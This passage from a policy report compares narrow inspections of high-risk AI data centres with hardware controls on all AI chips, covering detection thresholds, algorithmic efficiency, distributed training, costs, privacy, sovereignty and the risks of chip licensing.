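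Owners could then return some chips for refitting. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested that engineers could design and test one version of a flexHEG in under two years and add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Using CNAS's estimates, they allowed two to five years for development and about four more for new chips to replace old ones. They thought refitting old chips instead could take only one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. The total would be three to seven years with refitting, or six to nine without it.

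A firmware update would be quicker, but owners could refuse to install it. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling it with important security fixes, which might persuade an ordinary company but not a state with a secret project.

Each year of delay adds greatly to the legacy stock of chips without the device. If growth continues at its recent pace, the world will have about 54 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 140 million at the end of 2027 and 350 million at the end of 2028. If all new chips carried the device from January 2027, the 54 million H100-equivalents without it would make up only about 15% of the total after two years, but they would still be enough for more than 300 simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. If the requirement began in January 2029 instead, the legacy stock would be 350 million. Growth may well slow before then, and old chips eventually go out of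 service, but neither is likely to solve the problem within a few years.

### Should gaming cards be exempt?

Some gaming cards are powerful enough to count as AI chips, but Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them. They doubt that states or large companies could secretly use gaming cards on a large scale, because intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would notice. They also think too few cards exist for anyone to stockpile enough without attracting attention.

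This seems right for frontier training. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's performance score, so a run the size of Grok 4's would take nearly 480,000 cards for 90 days. The cards also have less memory than data-centre chips and slower connections to one another, which would make training harder. The argument is weaker for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. By the same measure, that would take about 9,500 cards, which a determined buyer might collect through many small purchases.

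For smaller users, Aarne and Petrie rely on developers keeping the weights of powerful models on protected chips, out of reach of criminals with gaming cards. This part of the case for an exemption no longer holds, because anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro. At half a byte per weight, a model of that size would fit in the combined memory of about 60 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, although it would run slowly.

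Their remaining, more practical argument is that people already own so many gaming cards that no government could recall them all, so controls on new ones would do little to stop criminals. Scher and colleagues likewise doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and say it would be wrong to try. Exempting gaming cards is therefore sensible, but even comprehensive coverage would then leave a real gap for police and better defences to deal with.

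Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could narrow it inexpensively with a small tax on consumer chips that can run any software or connect to each other at high speed. Most buyers would then choose something closer to a games console, which makes it difficult to run unapproved programs.

### China's own chips

Comprehensive coverage requires every country that makes AI chips to take part. Taiwan makes most of them, but much of the world does not recognise it as a state, which would complicate a treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan's status poses the same difficulty for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

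China is the harder case, because its government would have to let foreign inspectors into plants that it is developing partly to escape American control. Huawei accounted for only about 6% of AI chips in 2025, but even 1% of the roughly 34 million H100-equivalents that companies will probably add in 2026, or 340,000, could perform two training runs the size of Grok 4's at once. If Chinese plants made that many, none would carry the device unless the Chinese government agreed.

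If China stayed out, the members could refuse to sell it chips and chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues would also use economic pressure, and *The Closing Window* suggests that a few uncooperative states might be manageable through pressure or the threat of force. It is hard to imagine this working on China, which has nuclear weapons and has kept making AI chips despite years of American restrictions. Scher and colleagues do not count on coercing China. They want it to lead the agreement with the United States, but concede that neither country was worried enough in 2025 to halt AI development.

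If China did join, it would need to trust the device. After its complaints about the H20, it would be unlikely to accept a sealed American processor that could disable Chinese chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that rival countries design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. The blocs might also build enclosures for each other's chips. But they should not build each other's guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

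Chipmaking equipment would cause a further dispute. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would normally let members buy AI chips, but its executive council, initially the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously to each transfer of chipmaking equipment. Otherwise a country could join, build up its factories and leave. The United States and China would both have a veto, but China would give up more because American chip designers can already use TSMC's plants.

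A country with its own chip industry could still leave the agreement by going back to making chips without the controls. Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually because the chips already in use would keep applying the agreed rules, which would give other countries time to respond. They note that no country has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips and suggest keeping it that way, though American export controls have pushed Huawei towards a domestic supply chain.

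### Moving chips to fewer sites

Governments might get much of the benefit of comprehensive coverage sooner by moving AI chips into a limited number of monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues think this is the only workable choice for now, other than destroying the chips, because today's chips lack secure mechanisms.

Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay in place once inspectors had secured them. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to larger sites. Their owners would keep ownership of the chips and use them over the internet, as cloud customers do now. Governments could encourage the move by offering cheap electricity or buying the chips. Registering the largest sites might take days or weeks, but moving the smaller clusters could take longer, because some countries would have to build more data-centre space.

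If nearly all AI chips were consolidated in known sites, targeted controls on those sites would cover nearly all AI chips. Steering small customers towards cloud services, as *The Closing Window* recommends, would start this consolidation before any treaty. If an average site held 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 540 sites could hold all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues.

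Inspectors, cameras and power measurements could do some of what on-chip mechanisms cannot yet do, but inspectors would still have to find out what remote customers were running. The draft treaty lets people use existing models, so a criminal could run Kimi K3.1 Pro on a rented server at a monitored site.

Military data centres pose another difficulty, because a government may refuse to admit foreign inspectors and its rivals may then suspect it of training forbidden models there. Scher and colleagues would allow fewer visits and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. This may be the best compromise available, but it would rely heavily on equipment still in development.

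### What happened with nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspections also started narrowly. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the IAEA at first inspected only research reactors. During the 1960s, it extended inspections to every kind of declared nuclear facility. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, then required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, though in practice inspectors checked what governments had declared.

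The system worked well at declared sites. In about 50 years, no state is known to have tried to take enough material for a bomb from a facility under these agreements. States that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead, and inspectors missed those in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to making a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting.

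According to Baker, experts think the negotiators left this gap partly because they expected intelligence agencies to report secret sites and thought most states could not build a complete nuclear programme in secret. Targeted controls on AI chips depend on similar assumptions about who could assemble a large cluster unnoticed.

After Iraq, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice, and test it for traces of nuclear material. Baker knows of no state that has built a secret plant for making nuclear fuel or bomb material while under a protocol. That is encouraging, but the system has had little testing, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under one. Inspectors still depend on tips from national intelligence agencies. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished checking for undeclared material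 in 60 of the 132 states with protocols.

This history supports starting with high-risk data centres if the alternative is to wait for an agreement on all AI chips, because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. However, expansion was slow where it needed new legal powers. The IAEA could adopt some new inspection methods by majority vote, but the new powers required each state to ratify its own protocol, and many had not done so three decades after Iraq. An agreement on high-risk data centres should therefore let inspectors visit undeclared sites from the start, even if they rarely do.

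The comparison with nuclear material is limited because uranium and plutonium give off radiation and leave particles that inspectors may find long after the material has gone, while chips leave no such trace. Chips do have one advantage, which is that a working chip can prove its identity with a private key.

Inspectors can count chips much as they weigh plutonium, but they can learn little from the count about what a model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors compare physical measurements with objective standards, and that no comparable test can reliably detect a harmful AI system in advance. A model's weights can also be copied, unlike plutonium.

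The Non-Proliferation Treaty also left five countries with their nuclear weapons and required inspections only of the others. An AI agreement would have to bind the United States and China, which have the most advanced models. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer match, because each side inspected the other's bases despite deep distrust. But the 1991 treaty limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers, whereas there are tens of millions of AI chips.

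The amount of material inspectors must look for is also much more stable in the nuclear case. The IAEA assumes that a bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium. Critics think the true figure is lower, but it does not fall every year. *The Closing Window* reports estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold for the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given AI capability. Even at the slowest rate, a training run that now occupies 3,200 H100s for 90 days would need only about 120 three years from now.

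## How small a cluster can comprehensive coverage reach?

A falling compute requirement is a problem for inspectors because small clusters are harder to find than large ones. In a study of this problem, Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping the misuse of chips at monitored sites, making sure new chips go only to such sites, and finding hidden older chips. For each, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the training run or cluster size below which a policy stops working. Their forum post on the study, *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggests that a pause in AI development might be enforceable only while training runs stay large enough.

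They expect the monitoring of known sites to keep working for small clusters, because inspectors check each chip individually and can cut the power to a whole site as a last resort. Monitoring would cost more because there would be more sites. Tracking new chips should also keep working, because a secret chip plant would be larger and easier to spot than the data centre it supplied.

As data centres shrink, the search for hidden chips is the first part of comprehensive coverage to fail. A smaller data centre looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more buildings of that size to check. Yet most of the policies in the eight proposals compared deal with chips that inspectors already know about.

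If tracking new chips works, inspectors have to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement begins, because the hidden stock can't grow afterwards. But Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only technical feasibility. They assumed that governments would carry out the policies properly, and did not examine how the United States and China would check that the other was doing so. In practice, enforcement could fail at larger cluster sizes than they suggest.

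### Cooling and power

Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it is visible in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building is a good clue that it is a data centre.

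| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears | Chance of detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | Almost none |

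Electricity records are a second way to find data centres, which use nearly as much power at night as during the day. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which inspectors could plausibly check one by one. They would have to rule out smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, which have similarly steady demand. At 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, as well as millions of other businesses that use about as much power. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's help, which a hostile government could forbid.

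From this evidence, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. They warn that this figure rests on a single analysis, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Those four misses can't show that smaller sites are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may do better with methods they don't publish.

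The figure will also change as chips improve. Satellites detect signs of heat, and newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the largest site that can escape notice will hold more H100-equivalents each year.

Deliberate concealment makes the search much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They get a rough upper limit from Epoch AI's ownership data, which left about 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner at the end of 2025. They expect investigators could trace all but perhaps a million of these.

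Even that limit is uncertain, because tracing a chip to a buyer doesn't prove that the buyer still has it. A million H100-equivalents would be enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 each or a thousand of 1,000 each.

### What the proposed agreements would ban

How much this matters depends on the size of training run an agreement is meant to prevent. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that give figures for this. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the strictest, followed by a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button". *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) are the most permissive.

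| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires oversight of training above | Requires oversight of hardware or computing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not specified | Not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, or about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, or about 1,000 H100s |

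Aguirre's limits also count the computation used to run a model. Both of the more permissive proposals would also cap computing speed at the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s for Miotti and colleagues and 100,000 for Aguirre.

The bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Scher and colleagues want to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, so they set their limit a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024. This leaves a margin in case better methods make smaller runs dangerous. They estimate that developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Since many of those models are public, the treaty would not ban their use, but it would ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train any existing model.

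A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would affect far fewer developers. That threshold is twice Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. The computation used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If that trend continued after Grok 4, the largest training runs passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2025. Aguirre describes the threshold as a starting point that regulators could adjust.

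Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s as the largest cluster to leave unmonitored because few individuals own that many. Such a cluster would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of peak speed, it would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

The treaty also limits an unmonitored cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight, so any cluster that could hold the whole model in its chips' memory would have to be in a monitored facility.

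### A ban too low for satellites to enforce

A site with 1,000 H100s could easily break the strictest ban and still escape satellites. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and runs at 40% of that speed, then in one year, or about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the site can perform

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is more than twelve times the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, and the site would reach that limit in 29 days. The table shows how long clusters of other sizes would take, under the same assumptions.

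| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |

Suppose a secret project can run for a year. If satellites reliably find sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, they could support a ban at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP or higher. If a determined state can hide up to 100,000, that minimum rises to about 10²⁷, where Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre set their bans. A ban at 10²⁴ would require inspectors to find clusters of about 80 chips, which would fit in a shipping container.

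An agreement with a low limit therefore has to track chips from the factory onwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reaches the same conclusion because secret data centres may be hard to detect, several small ones may be able to work together, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. It adds that even relatively small data centres may need monitoring if the likely violators are well-resourced states.

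Tracking new chips doesn't locate those already missing. If a million H100-equivalents are unaccounted for, they could perform more than 12,000 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, but only about a dozen of 10²⁷. Each of the larger runs would also need about 80,000 chips working together, and sites that large are difficult to hide. A strict ban could restrain law-abiding companies immediately, but for years nobody could be confident that it had stopped everyone else.

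### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

Even if inspectors could find every site above some size, the size that mattered would keep shrinking. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *f* each year, the time it takes to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP is

log(100) ÷ log(*f*) years.

This is about 4.2 years for a threefold fall. Scher and colleagues use that rate, which comes from a 2024 study of language models released up to 2023. More recent estimates vary widely.

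| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | 2.5-fold (range 1.5 to 7.5) | 5 years (2.3 to 11) |
| 2024 study used by Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) | 2 years (1.2 to 6.6) |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 1.1 to 1.7 years |

The lowest figure comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which studies whether AI could speed up its own development. The figure combines four estimates, with the most weight on how quickly the cost of running a model has fallen, so it is less useful for judging how small a secret training run could be.

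The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty. For each of several capability levels, the paper finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and measures how quickly the compute required fell. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall per year, while a weighted average of the same data gives 60-fold. The forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200.

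Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this evidence and gives a best guess of tenfold. It warns that some of the trends depend on a handful of models. Tenfold is probably the most useful single figure because it is meant to cover all stages of training, but the evidence is too weak to put much trust in any one number.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP now takes about 8,000 H100s for a year. If the requirement fell threefold a year, 1,000 would be enough in less than two years, and 16 in less than six. If it fell tenfold a year, 1,000 would be enough in about 11 months, and 16 in less than three years.

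Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Their treaty would restrict some AI research as well as chips because, they say, such progress would otherwise eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous.

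The requirement might fall more slowly under a strict agreement. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) looked at how much computation researchers had used to develop better training methods. If past trends continued, by 2028 half of the methods that needed a meaningful amount of computation would take at least 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, and the typical project would use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A limit near these levels may therefore slow the search for better methods.

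Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern transformer's advantage over an older design grew from about 6-fold to 26-fold as computation increased 30-fold. A small hidden cluster might therefore gain less from such improvements than the average rates suggest.

However, much of the recent progress probably came from better training data, including text generated by stronger models. A small group can use such data too. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT was trained on the outputs of a larger model and kept 97% of that model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute.

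### Training spread across several sites

The calculations so far assume that a secret developer puts all its chips in one place. If the developer could split a training run among many small sites, inspectors would have to find clusters far smaller than one that could handle the whole run.

Newer methods make this easier by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) separate two uses of this idea that people often confuse in policy debates. In distributed training, a developer links several clusters, while decentralised training uses computers contributed by a community.

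Large developers have an ordinary commercial reason to link sites, since one location may not have enough electricity. In a 2025 study, Sevilla and Troynikov found it technically feasible to train a single model across 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The sites would draw 10 gigawatts in total, an average of more than 400 megawatts each, so they would be easy to find by satellite.

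Training over the ordinary internet has reached a much smaller scale. The largest published run using this family of methods, Covenant-72B from 2026, trained a 72.7-billion-weight model with about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is almost half the strictest proposed limit but only about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. The model roughly matched Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

Rahman simulates larger runs in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and finds that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using sites too small to require registration, though at a higher cost than training in one place. The simulation extrapolates from experiments with models of at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies training in parallel to runs with up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact numbers very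 uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. The simulation assumes that the developer has enough fresh training data and can keep the project secret for up to two years, while inspectors look for it and employees could report it.

Distributed training makes looking for buildings less useful and tracking chips more useful. Because it wastes some computation, a developer needs more chips in total, and a registry covering most of the world's chips makes them harder to get. Rahman also recommends whistleblower programmes and memory limits for unregistered clusters. The treaty's 1,280-gigabyte limit is meant partly to hinder distributed training, since a site with little memory can't train a large model efficiently.

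### Is it enough to govern the frontier?

One reply is that governments need to control only the most advanced models, which keep getting harder to train in secret. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is 150 times the size at which satellites seem to become reliable at detecting data centres. If regulators raised their threshold as the largest training runs grew, they could continue to monitor only a few enormous sites.

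This is a good reply if the aim is to see what the leading developers are doing or to stop one from secretly racing ahead. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that governments satisfied with company safety reports and legal liability have less need to monitor every training run closely, but says they would be accepting less safety.

But a threshold that rises with the frontier would eventually allow anyone to train the models it once restricted. To restrict one of Toner's fixed capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, a government would have to keep its threshold constant, or lower it as training became more efficient.

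A site small enough that satellites might miss it could soon reproduce a capability that first took as much training compute as Grok 4. If the compute required fell threefold a year, 10,000 H100s running for a year could reproduce it after about 15 months of progress. If it fell tenfold a year, they could do so after about seven months. As long as companies are free to publish weights as quickly as Moonshot did, many capabilities will probably spread through downloads before anyone needs a hidden data centre to reproduce them.

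## What would each option cost, and who could abuse it?

Nobody has published a full estimate of what either option would cost. Ansari did not examine the economic costs of the 20 mechanisms, and Koopmanschap and Barten did not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Covering all AI compute would almost certainly cost more than covering only high-risk data centres, because even a small expense per chip adds up. It would also give more power to whoever controls the chips' permissions, and a single design flaw could affect far more chips.

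### Money and delay

Some costs hardly depend on how many chips a rule covers. Chipmakers have to design a mechanism and test its security whether they build it into a thousand chips or ten million. CNAS estimated that this work would take 18 months to four years. It suggested that the government could encourage the work without spending public money, by promising chipmakers better access to export markets once their chips had the required features. Avellar estimated that the servers for location pings would cost at most $12.5 million a year. An international body would need laboratories, a registry and permanent staff even if it oversaw only a few sites, but no one has published a budget for one.

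Other costs grow with the number of chips. The table compares a rule for 1 million high-risk H100-equivalents a year with one for all 34 million that companies will probably add in 2026. It uses the price from the Supermicro case, about $18,000 each, and assumes that thorough testing destroys a device. The percentages are illustrative because no one has published estimates of the real ones.

| Cost in one year | Targeted, 1 million | Comprehensive, 34 million |
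|---|---|---|
| Each 1% added to the price of the hardware | $180 million | $6.1 billion |
| Each 1% of computing speed lost | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 340,000 H100-equivalents |
| Destroying one device in 1,000 for testing | $18 million | $610 million |
| Destroying 3% of devices for testing | $540 million | $18 billion |

Inspectors would need to test 3% of devices for a 95% chance of catching a plot with 100 compromised devices. Newer chips cost less for the same computing power, so actual costs may be lower, but covering all AI compute would still cost 34 times as much on these items as covering only high-risk data centres.

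A loss of speed could be the largest cost. If a mechanism slowed all of the world's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by 1.3%, the lost computing power would equal Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A simple licence check might slow a chip very little, but a flexHEG's guarantee processor has to handle everything that enters or leaves the chip. Aarne and Petrie give overheads of 5% and 10% as illustrations, not estimates, of the cost of adding a second set of security components.

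Inspections also cost more as the number of sites grows. Chips that reliably blocked forbidden work by themselves could save some of this money, though inspectors would still need to check early devices for tampering.

Targeted controls can start sooner because inspections and location pings already work. Comprehensive controls that depend on new hardware would take at least five and a half years by Ansari's faster estimate, and companies are currently adding almost 3 million H100-equivalents a month. Once a rule requiring authorisation for large training runs took effect, every developer would have to wait for permission under comprehensive controls, but only listed sites would under targeted controls.

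### Privacy

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says location-check software would confirm a chip's approximate region without showing anyone its models, data or computations. It also says companies like Nvidia already collect more invasive information about their customers. Operators of offline data centres could use periodic audits instead of the software.

This is a fair answer to the claim that location checks are spyware. But giving a supplier technical data for maintenance is different from giving a government a list of who has which chips. Location checks also pose a security risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that hackers who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn the locations of chips used by the military or in critical infrastructure.

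Checks on workloads are more intrusive. Ansari cites Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, who warn that intrusive controls on compute could infringe civil liberties, and Sastry and colleagues, who warn that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry. An official might, for instance, use the registry to find a university group whose research the government disliked. Usage records can also reveal commercial secrets, such as how much computing power a company is using for its next model. Covering all AI compute would extend these risks to universities, hospitals and businesses that nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

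Aarne and Petrie reply that a flexHEG would let users make deliberate statements about their work but would not allow arbitrary surveillance. Users would always know what they were disclosing and could refuse an illegal demand. This would protect them from secret monitoring, but less well from a government that punishes refusal. The protection also depends on the guarantee processor's firmware. Publishing the code would let users check what it discloses, but they would have to check every update too. Ansari thinks better engineering cannot fully remove the conflict between verification and privacy, because stronger verification generally requires users to give up some privacy.

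### Trade and sovereignty

Targeted controls treat customers differently, which some buyers would resent. A cloud company in Malaysia, for example, might have to accept checks that its competitor in Ohio does not. Comprehensive coverage would treat them alike, but only if every country that makes AI chips took part. If the United States acted alone, it would put an American control in every American chip, and Huawei could advertise chips without one.

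Critics think even location checks could drive customers away. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a mandate would raise doubts about the security and privacy of American AI technology by making it seem more closely controlled by the US government. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN presents the bill as a threat to global supply chains in *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that extra components and power use could make American chips less attractive, and that even a small loss of performance could slow the development of frontier models.

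Hoefer (2025) objects in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that honest companies would bear most of the burden. They would have to install unproven systems and deal with false alarms, while smugglers continued to hide behind shell companies and resellers. Hoefer prefers vetting customers, overseeing resellers and monitoring cloud services.

CNAS replies that the alternative, restricting exports to whole countries, also costs American firms sales and antagonises partners. If a chip's location or use could be verified, officials might approve more of those sales. Hoefer is right that location checks cannot replace vetting, but the two work better together because vetting cannot show what happens to a chip after the sale. No one has published an estimate of whether the sales gained would exceed those lost.

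The sovereignty problem is more serious for controls that can switch chips off. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants with their governments' consent and has no remote switch to shut them down. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that gives another country such power over their chips, however well it works technically. Ansari also cites Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who say that countries with few advanced chips have little opportunity to shape AI through rules on compute. Other governments would design the controls that these countries live under.

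### Who signs the licences?

Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips that each need a new American licence every 30 days. If the US government stopped renewing them during a trade dispute, all 100,000 chips would stop working within 30 days, even though nobody had misused them. A government could do the same to a domestic company that had criticised it. Ansari warns that large AI companies might influence the rules in ways that kept out competitors, academic researchers or open-source developers.

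Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. A region lock would give its operator less power, because it can stop all the chips in an area but cannot single out one company there. A fixed rule, such as a limit on training compute, would give its operator even less power, because it would apply equally to all users until someone changed it.

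Aarne and Petrie propose dividing the power to sign chip licences among several states. The potential for abuse depends on how many signatures a licence needs. Suppose three blocs hold signing keys. If a licence needed all three signatures, any bloc could shut down anyone's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, a chip would stop only if all three refused. Aarne and Petrie suggest the one-signature rule to prevent abuse, but it would let a bloc keep licensing chips that it had secretly moved to a forbidden project.

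Changes to the rules would require every bloc's signature, so that two blocs could not impose a rule on the third. This would make the rules slow to change, and the bloc most willing to take risks would in effect decide how strict they were. Voting would be faster, but if a change needed seven votes out of ten, a state with four votes could block it alone, and major powers would probably insist on having that many.

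Expiring rules create another opportunity for blackmail. If chips had to install an agreed update every three months, a bloc could threaten to stop AI computing everywhere by refusing to sign the next one. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the blocs, perhaps a majority, extend the existing rules. Letting a single bloc do so would be risky, because it could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own chips. Signing devices that record every signature might prevent this, but they need further research.

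Leaving out enforcement avoids most of these problems. If chips only verify what they do, nobody can use the mechanism to shut them down, though this also means that stolen chips keep working. Governments can still punish owners in other ways, as they can now, but courts and other states have a better chance to intervene before the chips stop working.

If chips always allowed a baseline of computation, users would be protected even with enforcement. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. A chip with an expired licence could still run anything as part of a small cluster with slow outside connections. It could also run any model the authorities had once approved as safe, and they could not withdraw that approval. Aarne and Petrie suggest making the permitted cluster about as large as malicious users could assemble anyway.

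It is hard to choose a baseline size that protects ordinary users without helping criminals. A baseline of 64 H200s would let an independent newspaper run Kimi K3.1 Pro even if the government disliked the newspaper, but would let a criminal group run it too. Aarne and Petrie also expect a baseline to be very difficult to build into early devices, so the first versions might lack one of their most important protections against abuse.

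### One flaw in every chip

A flaw in a chip's controls could remove its restrictions or stop it from working, and if all chips used the same design, one flaw could affect them all. Nvidia opposes kill switches for this reason, saying they would create a single point of failure and be a gift to hackers. It notes that its processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-control systems. A rule for data-centre AI chips would not cover most of those devices, but hospitals and other essential services also depend on data centres.

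The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries that attackers could disable American chips everywhere, and that older chips might keep a flaw for years after it was fixed in newer ones. Forced updates would help with flaws in firmware but could not repair flaws in the silicon. They could also be dangerous, because an attacker who stole the signing keys could send every chip a harmful update. Requiring signatures from several states would make this harder, since the attacker would need a key from each of them.

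Even an accident could be expensive. A chip that costs $18,000 and lasts five years costs about $10 a day. If a licensing failure stopped 50 million H100-equivalents for one day, about $500 million of computing time would be lost, not counting the damage to customers. If the failure affected only 1 million chips at high-risk sites, the loss would be about $10 million. Licences that expired on different days would limit the damage from a short failure, as would making chips slow down instead of stop.

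Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. A year later, a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw that let users encrypt messages so that the government could not read them, though the Center describes it as a way for outsiders to gain access. The case is therefore better evidence that people may escape a built-in control than that hackers will take it over. It also shows that customers may refuse the product, since only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

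Supporters of the Chip Security Act say such comparisons misrepresent it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill does not call for GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches. This is true of its immediate requirements, but officials could require stronger mechanisms later, so critics have reason to discuss those now. CNAS argues that on-chip controls need no secret back door. Openness would help experts find flaws, but an openly documented licence could still have flaws.

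The number of chips a flaw affects depends on its type. Ansari notes that even a state with specialised laboratories would struggle to break into thousands of chips one at a time. A firmware flaw or a back door added at the factory could affect them all at once. If such a flaw disabled the controls on every chip and everyone knew about it, the world would be roughly where it would have been without the controls. If only one state knew, it could race ahead while its rivals' chips remained restricted.

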